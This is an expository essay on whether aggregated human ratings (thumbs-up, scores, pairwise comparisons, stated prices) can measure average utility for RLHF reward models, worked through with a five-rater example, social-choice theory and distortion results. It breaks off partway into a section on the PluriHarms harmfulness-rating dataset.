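# Whether aggregated rating scores can stand in for human utilities in reward modelling

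## The question and the terms it needs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human judgements of earlier answers, then use its scores to train the system further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write rules for what makes an answer good.

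Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the steps. People judge sample answers to a prompt. A neural network learns to predict those judgements and outputs one number per answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher numbers. In the simplest version, people pick the better of two answers. In other versions they rank or score the answers, and the paper also lists approval marks as a possible format. Here, a rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid annotator or a user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

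Suppose five people mark the same answer and three of them give it a thumbs-up. If a model has to predict a mark without knowing who gave it, its best prediction is 0.6, and only that number reaches the next stage of training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. That is sensible for a question of arithmetic. But if three people want a blunt answer and two want a gentle one, there may be no common truth, and pooling their ratings then amounts to deciding how much each person's wishes count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms. Pooling many evaluators' comparisons yields a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed model of the labels and the loss function,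 rather than a neutral "human preference".

One proposal is that the number should measure how much people, taken together, value the answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) adopt it in *The Sign Estimator*, where the target for reward learning is the population's average utility, which they regard as a canonical measure of social welfare. For a fixed group of people, the average and the total rank answers in the same order. Whether pooled ratings can supply the average utility depends a good deal on what a utility is.

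### Utility and its scale

A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the difference between two utilities represents how strongly the person prefers one outcome to the other. A ranking gives only the order of preference. For example, someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, would give the same ranking whether they thought Bangkok was nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam.

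Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to get at the distances through gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* works the method through with these cities. Offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that pays out Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. Vary the probability until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1,

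u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff gives Bangkok a 4, and the new numbers describe exactly the same preferences. The rule u′ = 4u + 1 converts the old numbers into the new ones. In general, any two utility functions for the same preferences over lotteries are related by u′ = a·u + b, for some positive a and some b. Such a change can alter the zero point and the size of the unit, but it preserves the ratios between differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is always three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

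All this presupposes that people value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences never form a cycle. For any outcome between a worse and a better one, some gamble on those two is equally good (continuity). Mixing the same third prize, in the same proportion, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them (independence).

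Independence is the axiom that people are known to violate. In an example that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, and no utility function fits both preferences. Even a single person's utility function is therefore something of an idealisation.

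### Five raters and three answers

Take three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, and five raters. Three raters are of type X and two are of type Y, with these utilities:

| Answer | Each type X rater (three people) | Each type Y rater (two people) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Total utility is the sum of all raters' utilities for one answer, measured on a shared scale. C has the highest total, with B close behind, although three of the five raters like C least.

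The shared scale is a stipulation that nobody can observe in practice, and the lottery method shows why. A type X rater would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of A and otherwise C. A type Y rater would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of C and otherwise A. These fractions are all that the raters' choices among these answers can reveal about strength of preference. No lottery question can reveal that the distance from worst to best is 3 for one type and 10 for the other.

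Whoever picks the unit for the three type X people's utilities can give any of the three answers the highest total without changing any rater's preferences. Multiplying those utilities by a positive number k leaves the three people's choices the same, but the totals become 9k for A, 6k + 12 for B and 20 for C. C has the highest total when k is below 4/3, B when k is between 4/3 and 4, and A when k is above 4.

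Shifts do not cause this problem here. Adding 5 to all of one rater's utilities raises each of the three totals by 5, so their order does not change.

### Comparing one person with another

An interpersonal comparison is a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's. Anyone who adds utilities makes such a claim, and the choice of k above is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states precisely how much comparability the sum needs. Suppose that each person's utilities carry no more information after an arbitrary stretch and shift than before, with a separate stretch for each person. Then, by a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen, with three or more alternatives no rule can do all of the following:

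- handle every possible set of utilities
- produce a complete and consistent ranking
- respect unanimous preferences
- rank any two alternatives by people's utilities for those two alone
- avoid making one person a dictator

Kenneth Arrow had proved the corresponding result for plain rankings. If the stretch must be the same for everybody, while the shifts may still differ, the impossibility disappears and adding up utilities meets all five conditions. The sum therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero.

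Arrow thought there was no such unit, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This view came from the economics of the time, particularly from Lionel Robbins, who held that comparing different people's gains and losses is a value judgement without scientific foundation. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, replies that nobody can avoid the comparison, because any decision that isn't unanimous has winners and losers, and whoever makes it judges, at least implicitly, that the gains outweigh the losses. This seems right, and it applies to a developer who trains one model for everybody. But it shows only that somebody has to compare utilities, and gives no reason to believe that the numbers people enter on a rating form are a correct way to do so.

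The case for adding usually starts from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), which derived social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues cite his theorem to justify their target. The additive form does not determine the weights, such as k in the example. Harsanyi held that they may be objective if enough factual information is available, and that otherwise they rest on value judgements.

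Two proposals would make utilities comparable between people. The essay *Welfare Economics* defends interpersonal comparison with Francis Edgeworth's idea of the just perceivable increment of happiness, which could serve as a unit for everyone. Utilities could then be added if utility is felt happiness and if somebody could count the increments, but five-star ratings do not measure them. Relative utilitarianism instead treats everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, setting each person's lowest utility to 0 and highest to 1 before adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a moral doubt about comparisons of this sort, because it is not obviously fair to count a modest eater's contentment with cheap food as equal to the contentment of someone whom only caviar will satisfy.

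### Score ballots, approval ballots and the basic claim

On a score ballot each voter gives every alternative a number on a fixed scale, and the alternative with the highest sum or mean wins. The method also goes by the name of range voting. In symbols close to those of Hillinger, if s(i, j) is the score from voter i for alternative j, then the total for j is

S(j) = s(1, j) + s(2, j) + … + s(N, j),

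and the winner is the alternative with the largest S(j). An approval ballot is a score ballot with only two grades, 0 and 1. The voter says yes or no to each alternative and may say yes to as many as they like. A thumbs-up button collects approvals.

The case for reading such totals as utilities rests on one conditional claim. If every score is the rater's true utility, and all raters use one shared scale, then S(j) is total utility and the highest sum picks the best answer. On a ballot from 0 to 10, the type X raters would write 3, 2, 0 and the type Y raters 0, 6, 10, so C would win with sums of 9, 18 and 20. The claim is true more or less by definition, so the difficulty is whether its conditions hold. Hillinger explicitly makes it a condition that scores can be interpreted as cardinal utilities, meaning numbers whose differences have meaning.

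That condition makes three separate demands. Raters must know their own utilities. They must report them without exaggerating, which means moving scores towards the ends of the scale to gain influence. And a given number must stand for the same amount of value whoever writes it. In the example, an approval ballot fails the condition even if nobody exaggerates, because each rater has three levels of utility but only two grades to express them.

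Hillinger is more hopeful about a common scale than the argument allows. He compares voting to measuring sticks against a metre rule: the scale exists independently of the things measured, and putting everyone's scores on it makes their gains and losses commensurable. But a metre is the same length whoever uses it, whereas some people are tougher graders than others, so an A from one need not be a stronger sign of quality than a B from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the key challenge for any method based on grades. A type X rater who has never met a type Y rater could sincerely give answer A a 10 because it is the best answer on the screen.

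Raters may also believe they are reporting a judgement rather than a preference. Hillinger often speaks of judgements where others say preferences, because a teacher's mark expresses a view of the student's work, not a liking for the student. Developers likewise ask many annotators which output best meets a criterion such as helpfulness, and Conitzer and colleagues list the relation between such judgements and people's actual preferences among the open questions. A sum of helpfulness marks could accurately total the marks without being a sum of anyone's utilities.

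### How reward modelling differs from an election

With three answers and five raters, the problem looks like a small election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, found that the two differ in their alternatives, inputs, result and evaluation of the result.

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that every voter has a view of all of them. In reward modelling, each rater sees a small share of the answers, each answer reaches a small share of the raters, and nothing guarantees which raters get which answers. If all five raters score everything, the mean utilities are 1.8 for A, 3.6 for B and 4 for C. If only type X raters see C, its mean falls to 0, even though everyone is honest and uses the same scale. Sums are also unreliable, because an answer can gain points just by reaching more people. A rater who scores everything 5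 points higher than others raises whichever answers they happen to see relative to the rest, unless the developer estimates and removes that rater's offset. Comparing raw scores across different sets of raters therefore requires a common zero as well as a common unit, whereas utilitarian addition needs only a common unit when everybody rates everything.

An election ends when the votes are counted, but a reward model must go on scoring answers that no rater has seen, to prompts that nobody had thought of. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalisation this requires: from rated answers to new ones, from chosen prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to the wider population. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), drawing on Dai and Fleisig, adds that the language model itself changes during data collection, so the set of candidate answers changes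 too. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt together with its answer as the alternative and assume that all such pairs are comparable, so one scale has to cover both a cake recipe and a reply to someone in distress. In 2024 they complained that research on RLHF had focused almost exclusively on generalising to new outputs and had neglected how to aggregate the preferences of people who disagree.

Elections and reward models also differ in whether margins matter. C wins an election whether it beats B by 2 points or by 15, but a reward model gives each answer a score, and later training uses the differences between scores. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), up to a common factor, where β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards. If the reward is mean utility, C leads B by 0.4, so the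 odds of C against B rise by a factor of about 1.5 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in this way during later training. A ballot that reliably identifies C as the winner could therefore still be a poor source of rewards if it gets the gap between C and B wrong.

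## What to ask raters: approvals, scores, comparisons or prices

Suppose that all raters know their own utilities and answer honestly. A developer can ask them whether an answer is good enough, how good it is on a scale, which of two answers is better, or how much they would pay for the better one. These questions reveal different amounts about utility, and in the example with five raters they don't all pick the same winner. (Real raters also give different replies on different days, which is a separate problem.)

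### Approvals

A rater who clicks thumbs-up reveals that the answer met some standard. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024), a paper on letting voters divide a public budget, defines a threshold approval vote as a list of every alternative whose utility to the voter exceeds a threshold. The approval totals depend heavily on the threshold, and one way of setting it makes approvals measure utility correctly on average.

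Rescale each rater's utilities from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best, as relative utilitarianism does, and call an answer's place on this scale v. For type X raters, v is 1 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C. For type Y raters, it is 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C. Now draw a threshold T at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and let the rater approve the answer if v is above T. The threshold lands below v with probability v, so

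P(approval) = P(T < v) = v.

The expected number of approvals for an answer is therefore the sum of the raters' rescaled utilities:

- A: 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3
- B: 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, credit a closely related argument to Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia. In that version, each person casts one vote, choosing each alternative with probability equal to their utility for it, so an alternative's vote count is an unbiased estimate of its total utility. Gölz and colleagues add that the reasoning would extend to any reply whose probability is a linear function of the rater's utilities.

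A developer could implement the random threshold with the lottery method. The developer would draw T, then ask the rater whether they would rather have this answer or a gamble that gives their favourite answer with probability T and their least favourite otherwise. Each question yields only a yes or a no, so the estimate is noisy. The expected approval rates of B and A are 64% and 60%, and the developer would need about 570 raters, in the same three-to-two mix, for that gap to be twice its standard error.

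The estimate also depends on the scale used to make it. C has the highest total utility, but B comes first here because each rater's scale runs from 0 to 1, whether their best and worst options differ by 3 units of utility or 10. If the thresholds were drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 on the shared utility scale, the expected approvals would be 0.9, 1.8 and 2, proportional to the total utilities of 9, 18 and 20, but nobody can observe that scale.

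People who click a thumbs-up button do not draw their thresholds at random. Suppose they all use the same fixed threshold on the 0-to-1 scale. Then A gets three approvals and C gets two for any threshold between 0 and 1. B gets five if the threshold is below 0.6, three if it is between 0.6 and 2/3, and none if it is higher. So raising the threshold by less than 0.07 can take B from unanimous approval to none.

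An honest rater might naturally approve every answer that beats the average of those on offer. The average is about 1.7 for type X raters and 5.3 for type Y raters, so both types approve B, which they value at 2 and 6. A gets 3 approvals, B gets 5 and C gets 2. This puts B far ahead of A, although their rescaled utilities are almost equal. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people would not help, because the error is a bias. More generally, the chance of approval equals the share of thresholds below v. If most thresholds are near the middle of the scale, approval rates exaggerate differences there and are almost the same for a good answer and an excellent one.

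Researchers measure the utility that a fixed threshold can lose in terms of distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that in the worst case people get half the utility they could have had. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) reports a result by Ebadian and colleagues that one well-chosen threshold keeps distortion to the order of √m, where m is the number of alternatives. According to *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), asking about t thresholds lowers the best possible distortion to the order of m^(1/(t+1)), for methods that may randomise and that choose a fixed number of winners. With 100 alternatives, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10 for one threshold, 4.6 for two and 3.2 for three. These guarantees assume that each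 voter's utilities add up to 1, which already settles how one person's utilities compare with another's.

### Scores

Scores have more levels than approvals, so rounding distorts honest ratings less. If all five raters give their worst answer one star and their best five, a type X rater's exact position for B is 3.67 stars, which rounds to 4, and a type Y rater's is 3.4, which rounds to 3. The rounded scores sum to 17 for A, 18 for B and 13 for C, compared with 17, 17.8 and 13 without rounding. Five raters are therefore enough to rank the answers B, A, C, the same order that the random thresholds needed hundreds of raters to produce.

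There is also a statistical argument for asking for numbers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies cases where a model's input omits something that affects people's judgements, such as who is judging. It shows that least-squares regression on utilities, which minimises squared prediction errors, still converges to the mean utility of each answer. If scores were utilities, a developer could pool them and recover the average utility without knowing who gave which score.

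Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that rating scores can be treated as utilities, because an answer rated 1 on a five-point scale is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5. Their objection is too strong as stated, since adding utilities requires equal steps between scores, not meaningful ratios. But nothing guarantees equal steps either. A rater might honestly move from 1 to 2 stars for a slight improvement and from 4 to 5 only for a dramatic one. Earlier researchers also worried that numbers would be noisy and hard for raters to calibrate, which is one reason why most alignment data consist of comparisons.

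### Comparisons and the Borda count

A comparison amounts to an approval in which the other answer sets the threshold. If an answer is compared with one drawn at random from the pool, its chance of winning is the share of the pool that the rater likes less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general form of this identity. An answer's chance of winning would match its rescaled utility if the pool were spread evenly in utility between the rater's worst and best answers. Otherwise, it depends on which other answers are in the pool.

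Counting such wins over all pairs and raters gives the Borda count. Each type X rater prefers A to B and B to C, so gives A 2 points, B 1 and C 0. Each type Y rater gives A 0, B 1 and C 2. The totals are 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, which reverses the order by total utility. A therefore wins with the lowest total utility, even though every rater compared honestly.

A reward model does not count wins explicitly. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer a beats answer b depends on the difference between their rewards:

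P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if a developer fits one set of rewards to everybody's comparisons, with every pair equally common, the rewards rank the answers by Borda count. The fitting procedure raises an answer's reward when the answer wins more often in the data than the formula predicts, and lowers it when the answer wins less often. It stops when every answer's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. Of any two answers, the one with the higher reward has more predicted wins, because under the formula it does better against each of the other answers and beats the lower-reward answer more than half the time. So the answer with more observed wins must get the higher reward.

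In the example, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by three raters to two. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. They imply that A beats C 63% of the time and beats B 57% of the time, but both true figures are 60%. No single set of rewards can reproduce the data, because the formula describes a single judge who is slightly inconsistent, while the data came from two consistent groups who disagree. Developers may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the training objective carries out a Borda count even when its designers mean to stay neutral about aggregation.

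Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the result in a simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either double the number or zero, depending on a coin flip that the model couldn't see. The mean utility always equals the number, so 0.9 is better than 0.7. But 0.9 wins only about half of its comparisons, while 0.7 wins about 80%, because an option gains few extra wins when its utility doubles and loses nearly every comparison when its utility is zero. The learned rewards closely followed the win rates and departed from the mean utilities.

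The two orders agree if people's deviations from the mean utility are independent across answers, follow the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild regularity condition. The example is far from meeting these conditions, because utilities for A lie within 1.8 of their mean, those for C lie 4 below or 6 above theirs, and whoever likes A dislikes C.

No algorithm could solve the problem using these comparisons alone. Suppose that type X raters valued B at 2.9 instead of 2. They would still rank A first, B second and C last, so every comparison would come out as before, but B's total would rise to 20.7 and overtake C's 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that, even with unlimited comparisons, any method that always returns the same rewards for the same data will misorder the mean utilities for some population. The random-threshold approvals would have reflected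 the change in B's value, since B's expected count would rise from 3.2 to 4.1.

Comparisons ignore how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which can hurt a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Comparisons therefore train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority and seriously harms those who need the money. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. It is reasonable to want a rule that limits the influence of very intense preferences, but a developer should adopt one deliberately, since the resulting number does not measure total utility.

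### How inconsistent choices reveal intensity

The argument so far assumed that raters always pick the answer they value more. If they sometimes slip, and slip more often when two answers are close in value, then the frequency of slips carries information about the size of the difference. Gölz and colleagues build their analysis on this idea. They give every rater a separate Bradley–Terry formula, using that rater's own utilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

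P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(a) − u(b))).

The higher the temperature β, the more consistently raters pick the better answer. At β = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks the better answer only 62% of the time when the gap is 0.1.

Dividing the example's utilities by 10 puts them on this scale. The average share of comparisons that each answer wins then depends on β as follows:

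| Consistency of the raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| β = 5 | 44% | 55% | 51% |
| β = 20 | 56% | 53% | 41% |
| No slips | 60% | 50% | 40% |

When raters are very erratic, the win rates rank the answers by total utility. The answers differ little on the 0-to-1 scale for the type X raters, so those raters nearly cancel each other out and the type Y raters decide the result. As raters become more consistent, B overtakes C and finally A overtakes both. The order is correct at β = 1, but C leads B by barely one percentage point, and establishing that lead would take on the order of ten thousand comparisons of each answer.

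Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can guarantee with unlimited comparisons of this kind, one from each rater. They prove that for a large number of answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The bound is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. To gauge a realistic β, they suppose that a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one in 1% of cases. That makes β about 4.6 and the bound about 2.34, which they consider quite a reasonable worst case.

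The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no information. Take β = 5 and many answers, one of them special. About 2.5% of people value the special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Every answer then beats every other exactly half the time, because the few people with a strong preference balance the many with a faint one. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.025 and the rest have just under 0.01, a ratio of 2.53. But a method can only guess from the comparisons which answer is special, and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong. The loss arises because the formula flattens out at large gaps in utility. A gap of 1 is a hundred times as large as a gap of 0.01, but it moves the probability of choosing the better answer only about 39 times as far from 50%.

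The lower bound also holds if each rater gives several comparisons, provided the method does not favour an answer that loses to every other answer. A method that tracked which comparisons came from the same rater might do better.

Standard training does worse than the bound. When nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most the square of the expression above (about 6.4 at β = 5), and for large β it is at least roughly β, which is twice the optimum. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original. Under that constraint, Gölz and colleagues found cases where RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, and they found that it has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. In the exponential case, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never produces.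 The fitted rewards describe that answer well but rank the other two answers in the wrong order, and training can realistically choose only between those two.

A different method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), matches the lower bound exactly, with or without the constraint. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average in pairwise comparisons, and it doesn't assign each answer a single reward. In the example at β = 5, it chooses C, which beats A 50.7% of the time and B 51.4%, although B has a higher average win rate than C. If raters never make mistakes, it chooses A, as the Borda count does.

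The exponential result may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, re-examines it for RLHF with clipped rewards, which are kept within set limits. The paper focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the model produced before RLHF, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

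All these bounds rest on strong assumptions. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale, that everyone has the same β, and that raters are drawn independently from the population the model will serve. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time, so it does not address whether judgements carry over to new prompts. The shared β is the most questionable assumption, because the comparison of utilities between people depends on it. Choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap, so a careful rater with mild preferences can look the same as a careless rater with strong ones. A developer who assumes the same β for both will wrongly treat their preferences as equally strong.

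It is also odd that the guarantee improves as raters become less reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, confirm that the optimal distortion approaches 1 as β falls towards zero, and that perfectly consistent choices carry no information about intensity. They propose to recover some of the loss by serving different answers to different groups. In the example, giving A to the type X raters and C to the type Y raters would produce a total utility of 29, more than any single answer can. Their test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Averaged over runs, the distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 for their method and 1.28 for NLHF. Both figures are well below the theoretical worst cases, which is encouraging. However, the study measured people's welfare by their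 held-out coffee ratings, so it assumed that ratings measure utility and cannot be evidence that they do.

### Prices

Whitfill and Slocum deny that slips measure importance. A rater would almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the two choice frequencies are nearly identical, the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as equal. This is a strong objection to inferring how strongly raters prefer something from how inconsistently they choose, since slips depend on how easy a difference is to see as well as on how much it matters.

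They also prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from ordinal data, which record only which response to a prompt is better. Unlike the results above, this impossibility theorem does not depend on disagreement between people. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts. The first model responds better to a medical question, and the second responds better to a request for a poem. Imagine two possible developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt. One cares more about medicine and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers the second. Both would give identical comparisons of responses to the same prompt, so any training algorithm must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they consider worse.

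The proof is short and convincing, but it covers only error-free choices between two responses to the same prompt. A rater who compared whole models, or said which of two improvements on different prompts mattered more, would supply some of the missing information without giving a numerical score.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask for prices. The rater states the most money they would be willing to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to make the difference between the two responses' rewards match that price. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this procedure finds the best available model if the prices are accurate and cover every pair.

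They collected over 25,000 such judgements from five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, on conversations from two public datasets. The raters reported that naming a price made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Two of the example prices look sensible. A rater put a high value, 6.34, on replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures, and a slightly fuller explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13.

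To check whether the prices carried information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on prices and another on plain comparisons, then tested how well each predicted unseen prices. The price-trained model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower, which shows that raters' prices follow a pattern that the direction of preference alone does not capture. But the test compared predictions only with stated prices, so it cannot show that those prices measure utility. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices do not follow the bell-like logistic curve which, they say, the Bradley–Terry model implies. This argument is weaker, because the model describes how one person's choice varies between two given answers and does not specify how large the gaps are across thousands of different pairs.

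In the most informative experiment, raters judged three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall, which served as an outside check on the training methods. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices selected the preferred model 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%. This is direct evidence that prices help with trade-offs between prompts. It deserves some caution because this set-up was one of several versions piloted and was expanded after it showed promising results.

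Ordinary chatbot training gave smaller gains. The price-trained model ranked the preferred response higher in 51.6% of held-out pairs, against 51.1% for the comparison-trained one. Weighting the pairs by price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, as it should for a method that concentrates on avoiding errors on high-priced pairs. The price-trained model did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, its win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9%, compared with 3.8% for the comparison-trained model. That is almost 55% more wins, as reported, but both models lost the great majority of their contests.

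A price measures utility only if further assumptions hold. Raters in the study stated prices but paid nothing, though Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the view that stated and paid sums are not very different. Overstating every price by the same factor would do no harm here, since the factor would cancel. The results would be distorted if raters overstated some kinds of improvement more than others, for instance if naming a large sum felt virtuous for safety but not for a better joke. The dataset also mixes prices with a different format, in which raters gave one reference improvement the value 1 and rated others relative to it.

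The paper also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth the same to a given person. This is plausible for one person at the small sums at stake with chatbot answers, but not across people, because an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is rich. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each type Y rater and a fifth of a unit to each type X rater, who is wealthier. A type X rater would then pay $15 to have A instead of C, and a type Y rater would pay $10 to have C instead of A. The amounts that all five raters would pay to have each answer instead of the one they like least add up to $45 for A, $42 for B and $20 for C. A wins because the type X raters are wealthier, even though it has the lowest total utility.

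Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by that rater's standard deviation. This removes any constant effect of income, along with real differences in how much people care. They justify the step with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the preference unchanged. But the theorem covers one preference and one constant, and they divide five people's prices, each by its own constant. That is harmless only if all five people's prices would have the same spread when expressed in the same units.

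They would presumably reply that they are not adding up different people's utilities, since they say explicitly that the preference to be maximised is the developer's and that they do not face a problem of social choice. Yet the instructions told raters to name the most that they themselves would be happy to spend, and in a separate check the raters agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. If the raters were all estimating the developer's priorities, much of that disagreement is error, and averaging will reduce it. If they were reporting their own preferences, the trained model mixes five people's wishes in proportions that nobody deliberately chose. A developer could remove the ambiguity by asking raters to price each improvement on the company's behalf, but the total would then measure what the company wants, not how much users value the answers.

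## Whether a rating measures a stable preference

Scores can carry more information about utility than comparisons, but only if raters have something definite to report. Suppose a type Y rater gives answer B three stars. That score is useful only if the rater has a view about B, would probably give it a similar score next week, and understands the question the same way the other raters do. If any of these conditions fails, the score is meaningless and rescaling it cannot help.

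Survey researchers have doubted for sixty years that people's answers always reflect stable preferences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, giving what researchers call non-attitudes. Psychologists have also studied constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option over another but give the rejected option the higher number. If raters did the same, developers would train their models in opposite directions depending on whether they asked for scores or comparisons.

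### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them, and they place ratings on a spectrum from no signal to strong signal. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, where they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

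| Kind of response | Example | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater improvises a judgement | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
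| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the task | A reply that merely repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These counts do not show how common non-attitudes are, because every case was chosen for being inconsistent. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. The greeting example is still convincing, because it is hard to imagine a change of mind that would move the rating of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" from 10 to 100.

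To estimate how widespread the problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%). They also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure is probably misleading. An appendix reports a 15-point gap in 55% of about 26,600 pairs with identical prompts, yet only 65 of the conflicting pairs in the main analysis had identical replies as well as identical prompts. Most pairs in the larger set presumably have different replies to the same prompt, and a rater can consistently score a good reply above a bad one.

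### The same request in different words

The second dataset is more informative about wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle illustrated a 0, and a request for help with trafficking children illustrated a 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

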